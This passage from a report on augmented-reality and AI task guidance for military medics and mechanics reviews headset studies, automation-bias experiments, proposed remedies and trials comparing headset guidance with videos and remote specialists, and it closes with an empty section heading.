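The participants wore a HoloLens 2 and fNIRS sensors. In one preflight scenario, Castelo and colleagues found a correlation close to 1 between errors and mental underload. One participant made few errors and mostly stayed in the optimal state for attention. Another made many errors, was mostly underloaded, and often stopped to leaf through the manual. In other scenarios, a pilot who had not flown for 20 years was overloaded in all three of their sessions, which was associated with errors.

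These cases are useful for forming ideas, such as giving an out-of-practice pilot a different version of the guidance, but they cannot show that mental load caused the errors. The two preflight participants differed in how well they knew the task, and that alone could explain both the errors and the brain readings. The classifier also rated someone struggling with a manual as underloaded, which is odd and may mean that the classifier was wrong.

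Differences in procedure length alone could produce this correlation. HuBar compares the seconds of error in each procedure with the seconds the participant spent in a given mental state, and longer procedures tend to contain more of both. For example, if a copilot is in error for 10 per cent of the time and underloaded for 80 per cent in procedures of 60, 120 and 240 seconds, the error times are 6, 12 and 24 seconds and the underload times are 48, 96 and 192 seconds. The correlation is exactly 1, even if errors are no more common during underload than at other times.

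Missing data reduce the sample further. Two of the scenarios had brain readings but no record of procedures or errors, and a third had gaps in the brain readings. Participants also flew between one and eleven sessions each, so someone who flew often can dominate an average. The 33 sessions are a fair test of whether HuBar can help a trainer find interesting moments, but seven people, most of whom were not pilots, are a weak basis for conclusions about pilots in general.

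### Graphics on the body or beside it

*Evaluating the Effects of Situated and Embedded Visualisation in Augmented Reality Guidance* (Vickery, Brand and colleagues, 2024) studied where graphics should go. The experiment simulated a medical emergency in an isolated place, such as a ship or a space station. Participants examined a manikin with an abdominal injury in 23 tasks, including attaching electrodes, measuring blood pressure and pressing on the abdomen to feel whether it was hard. All had first-aid certificates, so they resembled people with medical training who rarely use it.

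Everyone heard instructions from a virtual doctor and could read them as subtitles. The headset highlighted the correct spot on the manikin for one group and on a virtual copy floating above the manikin for the other. The researchers recruited 27 people and excluded four because of technical faults, which left 11 in the first group and 12 in the second.

| Result | Highlights on the manikin | Highlights on the virtual copy |
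|---|---|---|
| Fastest and slowest completion | 273 and 406 seconds | 277 and 560 seconds |
| Placing electrodes | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Pressing on the abdomen | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Average time looking at the manikin in precision tasks | 80.7 seconds | 60.5 seconds |
| Perceived workload (lower is better) | 25.6 | 37.7 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 81.6 | 68.3 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall speed or number of errors. Highlights on the body felt easier to use, but they were not always more precise. Vickery and colleagues think the tracking was at fault, because the highlights sometimes wobbled or drifted off the spot they were meant to mark. A fingertip is too small to tolerate the drift that an electrode patch can. Some participants said they were unsure whether to trust the marked area.

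This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure the drift. They also had to score the groups differently. For the first group they could compare the hand with the highlight on the manikin, but for the second they had to match camera images of the manikin with the virtual copy, so part of the difference in precision may come from the scoring. And since nobody did the tasks without AR, the experiment does not show that either display is better than a printed card.

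A small tracking error is enough to matter. If the headset's estimate of direction is off by one degree, a graphic 60 centimetres away shifts by

60 cm × tan(1°) ≈ 1 cm

That error would use up the whole 1-centimetre tolerance that Vickery and colleagues allowed for electrodes. It matters less for a tourniquet, which can go anywhere between 2 and 3 inches above the wound. For a needle with a margin of 1 millimetre, the direction would have to be accurate to within a tenth of a degree. An assistant should therefore draw a target no smaller than its likely tracking error, and switch to a spoken description when that target would be too large to be useful.

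The position of written information also matters. Vickery and colleagues cite an earlier project, MARSOP, in which attaching information to the user's body instead of a surface in the room halved the number of errors. A medic who keeps moving around a casualty may find text more easily if it stays near their own forearm than if it is fixed in the air on the far side of the patient.

### When the display takes the eye from the patient

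Attentional narrowing occurs when a person concentrates so hard on one thing, such as a highlighted target, that they stop noticing the rest of the scene. A soldier treating a casualty might follow an outline that the display puts on the left leg and miss blood spreading under the right one.

Vickery and colleagues' eye-tracking data show part of this effect. They excluded glances of less than 200 milliseconds at virtual objects, to leave out moments when the eyes only passed over something. People with the virtual copy switched their gaze more often, and in the precision tasks they looked at the manikin for about 20 seconds (a quarter) less, which is enough time for a patient's condition to change a good deal.

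But the experiment measured only where people looked, and it couldn't show what they missed because nothing unexpected happened to the manikin. Highlights on the body kept people's eyes on the manikin, yet someone can look straight at a patient and attend only to the highlight. A direct test would give the manikin a second bleed halfway through the procedure and count how many people noticed it with each display and with no display.

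Until someone runs that test on a military assistant, the safest design probably shows little and removes it quickly. For example, an outline of the tourniquet band can disappear once the band is in place, so nothing covers the wound when the soldier checks whether it is still bleeding.

### What soldiers found when they wore the headset

A headset can also restrict what the wearer can physically see, as the US Army found with the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). This combat headset from Microsoft combined night vision, maps and a link to the soldier's weapon sight. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it.

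The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, observed a large trial of the first version of IVAS at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment, and soldiers also fired on three ranges by day and night. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the company was more successful with its existing equipment. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them.

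Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, eyestrain, nausea, dizziness, neck strain or tunnel vision. Soldiers also complained of limited peripheral vision. Of those who felt discomfort, 80 per cent said it began within three hours, according to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022), which relays Bloomberg's account of the unpublished test report. A medic looking after a casualty for a day could not count on wearing such a headset throughout, and would do better to wear it only for difficult procedures.

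The IVAS trial showed that soldiers can perform worse with a display that gives them more information. An assistant on the same hardware would have had to make up for that loss before it improved performance overall. The results cannot isolate the effect of restricted vision, because the headset was also bulky, unreliable and poor in low light. IVAS was also not a task-guidance system, and the trial did not test whether soldiers could treat a wound or repair an engine with it.

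Later versions never had a comparable test. The Army planned an independent assessment of IVAS 1.2 for April 2025 but cancelled it, according to a later DOT&E entry under the same title. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* quotes a finding by Congress's audit office that version 1.2 had not adequately addressed users' complaints, including those about low light and weight on the helmet. The Army is now taking about 10,000 of the headsets out of use, Chomsky reports in *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage*.

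The replacement programme is called Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). Anduril and the smart-glasses maker Rivet were its first two suppliers, and Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort* reports that a third has since joined. Members of the 75th Ranger Regiment have tried Anduril's first prototypes, but no official results appear to be public. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that the company's next version will have a horizontal field of view almost 70 per cent wider and that tests are due to begin in early 2027.

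A wider view would answer one of the main complaints about IVAS, but it also leaves more room for graphics. RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude* ("US Army tests combat AR glasses with Gemini and Claude support"), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, relays warnings from former soldiers and analysts at the research organisation RAND that soldiers will lose concentration if they have to listen to the radio, read the display and watch their surroundings all at once. The 2027 tests could check this by measuring how much wearers fail to notice around them, as well as how quickly they finish a task.

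## Why people follow wrong guidance and ignore right guidance

A soldier who understands an instruction still has to decide whether to follow it. Overreliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias has produced both forms of overreliance in settings such as aviation.

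Psychologists call the two forms errors of commission and errors of omission. A soldier makes an error of commission if he follows a headset instruction to put the tourniquet below the wound, although he can see where the blood is coming from. He makes an error of omission if the headset doesn't alert him that the wound is still bleeding and he moves on to the safety strap without looking. In the second case he has no instruction to question, so nothing prompts him to check the wound.

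### Students who stopped watching the gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, using a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

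| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41 per cent) | 0.18 (3 per cent) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65 per cent) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score, so it would have looked like a success in a test that reported only the total. But it also made the students miss events that they almost never missed without it.

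On average, the students guessed that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

These results suggest that an assistant that watches for errors could make a competent user worse at catching them. Suppose the assistant reports 75 per cent of errors and the user notices 59 per cent of the rest, as the students with an aid did. Together they catch about 90 per cent, while the students without an aid noticed 97 per cent. This estimate is rough, because a less reliable aid might keep people more alert. It also applies only to users who can recognise the problem themselves. A novice who cannot tell that a tourniquet is loose would still gain from the assistant.

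### Paper and electronic checklists

Airline crews showed a similar pattern in an early NASA simulator study. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared a paper checklist with two electronic versions, using 12 crews from a major airline who flew a routine trip of four short flights. In one electronic version, the crew had to acknowledge each completed item. The other sensed completed items and marked them automatically.

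The trade magazine article *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports on a simulation in which crews faced misleading signs of an engine fire. It says 75 per cent of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper one. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) analyses an engine shutdown in what appears to be the same simulation.

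If the 12 crews were divided equally, those percentages represent one crew out of four and three out of four. A difference at least that large would occur by chance almost half the time (p = 0.49, Fisher's exact test), so the result is much weaker than the percentages suggest.

Mosier and colleagues argue that an automatic checklist encourages crews to learn the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of from the aircraft itself. Similarly, a headset that put a tick beside "bleeding stopped" could lead a soldier to rely on the tick instead of checking the wound. They also warn that working from memory discourages people from gathering information. Soldiers who know the tourniquet steps by heart therefore need to practise the final check by looking and feeling, rather than just reciting it.

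Aviation Today also describes a simulated flight in which the engine alert system falsely announced a fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that there were five other indicators of engine fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet afterwards they wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice

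Recent experiments mostly involve clinicians making decisions at a desk. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known one, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
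|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

These drops are very large, but part of the gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave, because the comparison is between wrong and correct suggestions rather than between wrong suggestions and none.

Studies that recorded a judgement before and after the advice avoid this problem, and at least one found a smaller effect. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports a radiography experiment in which wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.

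The participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study using short written cases, were mostly nurses. They reported trusting wrong AI recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

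Specialists doing their own job may be better at resisting bad advice. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted the wrong prediction in 12 of those 120. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent where experts did realistic work.

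A soldier treating a friend differs from both groups. He has more reason to get it right than an online worker does, but he lacks a pathologist's knowledge.

Evidence from hands-on medical work is scarce. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has deliberately given ultrasound operators wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. In the closest study, by Edström and colleagues and summarised in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, twenty operators scanned the same five patients and decided whether each needed a biopsy. Their accuracy was 69.8 per cent before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 per cent after.

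The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on who was holding the probe. Five patients are too few for firm conclusions, but the range suggests that in military use, the people least able to scan well may get the worst advice and be the least able to recognise it as bad.

### Pressure, experience and authority

Time pressure may make wrong advice more harmful without making people follow it more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25 per cent. The rate was about the same under time pressure, but the experts performed worse. The AI was presumably right in many of the 560 assessments, so the rate for wrong advice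 alone must be higher. Time pressure probably increases errors of omission more, since looking for unreported problems is the easiest task to drop.

Inexperience makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, so they are more likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject correct advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* studied medical students and primary-care doctors diagnosing ear infections. On its index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people, students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. On a second index, where values above 1 mean that people kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice, students scored 1.1 and the most experienced doctors 0.68. Experience helps people catch unreported problems only if they look. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had other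 indicators in front of them.

People rely more on an assistant that has been right before. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to encourage this reliance, but their experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much difference these made. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, although the accompanying text gives the opposite interpretation. A good record makes people especially likely to assume that nothing is wrong when the assistant says nothing. A mechanic who has checked behind the assistant 50 times and found nothing it missed has learned to see checking as a waste of time.

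The effect of rank is less clear. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate regardless of the label. Aviation Today suggests that people treat computers as authority figures. A soldier might well treat instructions from an army-issued headset almost as orders, and might also be slower to report a problem that an official system had missed.

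None of these experiments varied the adviser's military rank. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked West Point cadets and members of the public to identify aircraft. Participants gave their own answer, then received right or wrong advice from a supposed AI or human analyst with high or low confidence. To test the effect of rank, researchers could use this design but attribute the same advice to a private, a sergeant or a surgeon and see how often people changed their minds.

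Confident wording is also a plausible cause, but it needs a proper test. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that a language model's fluent text conveys more certainty than it deserves, but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. When an assistant fails to detect a problem, a display that reads "all steps complete" wrongly assures the user that there is none, more explicitly than silence would.

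### How false warnings hide true ones

Underreliance has a simpler cause. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that when people stop using automation, false alarms are often the reason.

In the earlier example of normal use, a watching assistant gave about 120 warnings per 1,000 steps, and only 15 were true. Users made 20 errors in those steps, so if they acted on every warning, only the five errors the assistant missed would remain. If they got tired of false warnings and acted on one in three, without knowing which were true, they would correct about five errors and leave 15.

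If the developer raised the warning threshold, users would probably take the remaining warnings more seriously. But they would also have more reason to assume that no warning means no error, even though the assistant would now miss more errors. Changing the threshold therefore reduces one form of misuse but increases the other. Reducing both requires better detection, or users who check the critical points whether or not the assistant warns them.

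### When guidance helps a novice and harms an expert

A calculation shows why the same assistant can help one user and harm another. Suppose its guidance is wrong on 3 per cent of steps, and users follow right guidance 95 per cent of the time and catch wrong guidance 20 per cent of the time. Users make no errors when they follow right guidance and always make one when they follow wrong guidance. When they ignore right guidance or catch wrong guidance, they perform as they would unaided.

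If u is the user's unaided error rate, the error rate with guidance is

0.97 × 0.05 × u + 0.03 × (0.80 + 0.20 × u) = 0.024 + 0.0545 × u

With guidance, a novice who gets 10 per cent of steps wrong unaided would get about 2.9 per cent wrong, a reduction of 70 per cent. An expert's error rate would more than double, from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Guidance reduces errors only for people who get more than about 2.5 per cent of steps wrong unaided.

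The differences are larger over a whole procedure. If errors in the eight steps of applying a tourniquet are independent, the novice's chance of making at least one error falls from 57 to 21 per cent, while the expert's rises from 8 to 18 per cent.

Catching more of the wrong guidance helps both users, but the expert needs it more:

| Wrong guidance caught | Novice's error rate | Expert's error rate |
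|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2.1 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

The expert must catch about 69 per cent of wrong guidance to do as well with the assistant as without it. If the expert still catches only 20 per cent, the guidance must be wrong on no more than about 1.2 per cent of steps for the expert to do as well.

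Some of these assumptions are unfair to the expert, who would probably catch more wrong guidance than the novice. If the expert caught 45 per cent of it, close to the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists got right despite a wrong suggestion, the expert's error rate would be 1.7 per cent, which is still higher than when working alone.

Other assumptions overstate the assistant's benefit. If a novice's poor camera angle or probe handling made the guidance wrong on 10 per cent of steps, the novice's error rate would be 8.7 per cent, only slightly below the unaided 10 per cent. The calculation also leaves out cases where the assistant fails to prompt the user. An aid's silence made Skitka's students perform worse than they would have unaided. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although a tourniquet in the wrong place matters more than an unsecured strap.

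No trial has measured all of these rates for military guidance, and the AdaptiveCoPilot study did not separate novices' errors from experts'. Armed forces should therefore measure the two groups separately, and they shouldn't make a device meant to help beginners compulsory for people who already do the job well.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

AI explanations have a poor record of preventing people from following wrong guidance. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. In another experiment it reports, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

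*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem. A soldier told to tighten a band because blood is still flowing can look for the bleeding, but a mechanic told to set bolts to a certain tightness because the manual requires it can't check that reason unless he has the manual open beside him.

Telling people that a system is fallible does not seem to help much either. Skitka's students knew that the aid, unlike the gauges, could be wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

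A confidence score for each instruction could be more useful than a general warning if the score is low when the instruction is wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes a diagnosis tool whose developers plan to display such scores. Clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 per cent when it did not. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool switched on (p = 0.058), but their confidence did not track whether it was right. The planned scores have not yet been shown to fix this. A detector may give a high confidence score when it mistakes a tendon for a nerve, and displaying that score would make the error more persuasive.

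Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Some learned in training that they must verify instructions, and others also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

| Remedy | Wrong instructions followed | Unannounced events missed |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect |
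| "Verify" on the display | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Training that they must verify | No significant effect (3.31 of six, against 3.84 with normal training) | No significant effect |
| Training about both kinds of error | Fewer (2.59 of six) | No significant effect |

Even after the best training, students followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, and nothing reduced the errors they made when the machine gave no prompt. The second crew member's failure to catch errors is especially relevant to armed forces, which often rely on a buddy to check, because the buddy adds little if both people rely on the machine.

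General education about AI may not be enough to stop people from following wrong guidance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model helped them with diagnosis, even when the model was wrong. This is probably the same trial as one listed in the bibliography of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a randomised trial on physicians trained in AI literacy.

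Training with planted errors would do more than telling people about errors, because they would experience being misled. An instructor could have the headset announce that a loose tourniquet is secure, then show the trainee the pulse he failed to feel for. Exercises would also need to include silent failures, since Skitka's training helped only with wrong instructions. The idea is sensible, but the experiments described here planted errors to measure people, not to train them, so they do not show whether the lesson would last.

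Requiring users to commit to their own judgement before seeing the advice has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces overreliance. Some overreliance remains, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave their own estimates first, and AI advice still moved those estimates across the 25 per cent threshold in the wrong direction 38 times and in the right direction 29 times.

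The method also takes time and requires the user to be able to form a judgement. A novice who doesn't know where a tourniquet should go can still say where the blood is coming from. An assistant could ask where the bleeding is before it gives an instruction, which would take a second or two and direct the soldier's eyes to the wound. For the few steps where an error could kill, procedural safeguards such as hold points may be more dependable than any attempt to change how people think.

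### Losing the skill to notice

A user who relies on guidance for months may also become less able to catch its mistakes. Much of the older evidence comes from cockpit automation. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist who led a study of pilots' skills, told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills tend to last. He distinguished these from cognitive skills, such as troubleshooting and tracking the aircraft's position, which require stopping to think.

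If the same distinction holds for medics, a medic who has applied many tourniquets will keep the feel for how tight the band should be. The ability to decide whether a wound needs a tourniquet, or whether to replace the tourniquet with a dressing after 90 minutes, may fade sooner. These are the decisions an assistant is most likely to take over.

Beginners face a different risk, because they may never learn the skill in the first place. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on people using language models for knowledge work, in which fluent help made people feel they understood a lot but taught them the least. People may learn more when they follow instructions with their hands. Armed forces could find out by testing people without the assistant before they start using it and again some months later. They need to know how well people perform without it anyway, because its battery could go flat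 at any moment.

### The UK–US trial on delegating to AI

In October 2025, British and American researchers studied what makes military medics willing to hand decisions to AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The trials used methods from In the Moment, a DARPA programme that investigates whether people delegate more readily to an AI that shares their priorities.

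The researchers first measured how each participant made difficult choices about whom to treat, in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants had to consider, for example, whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim, how long and how well a casualty might live, and whether to favour someone from a similar military background. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to it. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

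Dstl had not reported findings as of its March 2026 account. If people do delegate more to a medic who thinks as they do, that could help commanders understand why medics accept some systems and reject others. But participants did not know they were dealing with an AI, so the results may not show how they would treat a system they knew was an AI.

Willingness to delegate also doesn't show whether the trust is warranted. The researchers chose scenarios with no correct answer, which makes sense for studying values but leaves no way to tell good delegation from bad. An AI can also share a person's priorities without being competent. For example, a medic who puts tourniquets on too many minor wounds might feel most comfortable with an AI that does the same.

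Warranted trust means relying on a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions with known answers and gets 90 right. Two medics each accept 80 of its decisions, so they are equally willing to delegate. But the first accepts only correct decisions, while the second's 80 include all ten wrong ones.

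## Trials with medics, mechanics and pilots

Showing that guidance helps requires a trial with a comparison group, because a soldier could rely on a headset exactly when they should and still do no better than with a printed card or a short video. Few of the trials closest to military use tested AI-generated instructions. In most, people wrote the steps beforehand or a human expert gave them remotely.

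### Prewritten steps against a video

The most direct test of step-by-step guidance in a headset is a small trial. *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of Augmented Reality Just-in-Time Guidance* (O'Connor, Zamani and colleagues, 2024) recruited 30 emergency medical technicians (EMTs) with basic training and 30 more highly trained paramedics. The US Army's medical research command funded the work, and three of the authors worked for Charles River Analytics, which makes a related product.

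Each participant did three procedures twice on manikins: pushing air into the lungs with a bag and mask, putting a needle into a bone to give fluid, and needle decompression of the chest. Local rules expect paramedics to know all three but EMTs only the first. Half of each group watched an instructor's video and then worked from memory. The other half learned how to operate a HoloLens 2, then followed prewritten steps on its display as they worked. The display moved to the next step when the user said "next" or made a hand gesture, and the system did not monitor the procedure itself.

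Emergency physicians scored the work against a national examination checklist. Scores in the table are averages over both attempts, and times are for the first attempt.

| Group and procedure | Score, video | Score, headset | Minutes, video | Minutes, headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMTs, bag and mask | 82 per cent | 77 per cent | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| EMTs, needle into bone | 70 per cent | 60 per cent | 2.3 | 7.4 |
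| EMTs, chest needle | 68 per cent | 46 per cent | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Paramedics, bag and mask | 80 per cent | 71 per cent | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Paramedics, needle into bone | 82 per cent | 59 per cent | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Paramedics, chest needle | 71 per cent | 58 per cent | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The video group scored higher in all six comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in two of them, EMTs putting a needle into the chest and paramedics putting one into bone. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that performance was similar with the two methods, which is too generous to the headset. With 15 people in each group, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. For EMTs putting a needle into bone, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from the published averages runs from 2 points in the headset's favour to 22 points against it. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. For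 paramedics doing the same procedure, the gap is 15 points in the text and 23 in the abstract, and the average scores support 23.

The video group was also faster, by about 1.6 minutes on average. This was partly because the researchers didn't count the time spent watching the video, whereas headset users learned during the timed task. Practice helped EMTs using the headset, who scored about 10 points higher on their second attempt and cut their time to insert a needle into bone from 7.4 to 4.3 minutes.

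The design also favoured the video because people used what they had just learned, as O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a soldier may go months between a lesson and a casualty. A fairer comparison would show people the video months before the test and supply the headset on the day. The trial also had no group without instruction, so it did not test whether an untrained person does better with the headset than without it.

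Users' opinions did not match their scores. EMTs rated the headset's usefulness at 5.7 out of 7, against 5.1 for the video, a difference that could be due to chance. Paramedics were much less willing to use the headset again than the video (3.8 against 5.7). The trial therefore suggests that a headset like this is feasible and fairly acceptable to EMTs, but provides no evidence that it improves their work. The scores count checklist points, so they do not show how many patients would have ended up with a working line or a decompressed chest.

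In an earlier pilot, *Augmented Reality Technology to Facilitate Proficiency in Emergency Medical Procedures*, lay people and EMTs performed equally well with AR guidance on two of the same procedures. The guidance may have raised the lay people to the EMTs' level, or it may have kept the EMTs from performing better.

No larger follow-up to the 2024 trial appears to have been published. The broader evidence comes from small studies. *Applications of Augmented Reality for Prehospital Emergency Care* (Harari, Schulwolf and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 randomised trials with between 10 and 68 participants each. Eight favoured AR, five found no significant difference and one favoured the comparison group. All 14 trials were simulations, although the abstract mentions faster responses in "real-world applications". Eight of the trials used AR for training instead of guiding people through a task.

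A count of favourable trials also does not show what improved. In one of the eight, ten firefighters rated their own skills higher but did not perform significantly better. Two others tested headsets for triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency. In one, paramedics sorted more accurately with the headset. In the other, health workers from outside emergency medicine were slower with it and no more accurate.

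### A surgeon at the other end of the link

Results are better when a human expert gives the guidance. *Telemedicine Improves Performance of a Two-Incision Lower Leg Fasciotomy by Combat Medics* (Stark, Borger van der Burg et al., 2023) reports a trial of 36 NATO special operations medics in the Netherlands. A fasciotomy cuts open the four muscle compartments of the lower leg to relieve pressure that would otherwise kill the muscle. None of the medics had done one before. After a short lecture, each operated on an embalmed human leg. Half had help from a specialist in another room, who watched through a head-mounted camera and could draw on the displayed image. The rest worked alone.

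| Result | With a remote specialist | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Typical release of the front and deep rear compartments | Full | Partial |
| Medics who damaged muscle | 2 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Medics who damaged a vein | 0 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Median performance rating out of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean time | 19 min 39 s | 10 min 50 s |

The help probably reduced muscle damage, but the paper's statistics make this look more certain than it is. Stark and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both muscle and vein damage. Fisher's exact test, the method they name, gives about 0.005 for muscle and 0.23 for veins, so the difference in vein damage could easily be due to chance. They had also calculated that they needed 106 medics. The specialists who judged the results had supervised the medics and knew which of them had received help.

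Guided medics took almost nine minutes longer (95 per cent confidence interval roughly six to twelve minutes), not counting a few minutes spent positioning the headset. The delay is probably worth it in a fasciotomy, where the patient can lose the leg if a cut is incomplete, but it would be fatal for someone bleeding from an artery.

Because the medics working alone had no contact with a specialist, this trial can't show whether the headset was better than a phone. Rojas-Muñoz, Lin and colleagues (2020) came closer to making that comparison in *Evaluation of an augmented reality platform for austere surgical telementoring*. US Navy corpsmen in Virginia cut an emergency airway through the neck of a patient simulator, in a room with smoke and recorded gunfire, while surgeons in Indiana advised them. Each corpsman did the procedure once with the surgeon's voice alone and once with the voice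 plus a HoloLens. The headset sent the surgeon live video and showed the corpsman the surgeon's drawings, such as a line for the incision, over the simulated neck.

The researchers analysed 19 corpsmen. With the headset, 17 met all the critical criteria for a successful airway, compared with 12 with voice alone (p = 0.04). Average times were nearly identical, at 275 and 272 seconds respectively. Participants still felt that the headset had made them faster, although some found it frustrating.

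The surgeons could intervene during the headset procedures because they could see the work. On average they made four corrections per procedure, such as reminding a corpsman to check for breath sounds on both sides of the chest. They also talked for almost twice as long as they did without video. The improvement may therefore have come from the surgeon's view of the work, the drawings, the additional advice or a combination of these.

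In another trial, however, a phone worked as well as AR glasses. *Telemedicine Consultation in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Lietz, Goreis and colleagues, 2026) describes how 93 medical students and doctors each led a simulated newborn resuscitation twice, once alone and once with a remote specialist. The specialist advised them through a phone, a video station or HoloLens 2 AR glasses. Average scores rose from 33.0 alone to 38.4 with the specialist, out of 42, and the three devices worked almost equally well. The least-trained people improved most. Participants rated the AR glasses lowest for usability, mainly because of technical problems.

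All the guided runs used one emergency and all the unguided runs used another. Lietz and colleagues consider the two equally difficult, but any difference in difficulty would have affected the comparison between guided and unguided runs. This problem does not affect the similar results across devices, because everyone guided by a specialist faced the same emergency.

The results of the two trials can both be correct, because the tasks needed different help. Leading a resuscitation mostly means doing known steps in the right order, and a spoken reminder is enough for that. A cut in the neck has to be in the right place, which is hard to describe or check by voice. The glasses in the newborn trial also showed only the patient's vital signs, not drawings. For a tourniquet, a medic on the radio could remind a soldier to check for a pulse, but would need video to notice that the band was below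 the wound.

### A pocket card in a disaster exercise

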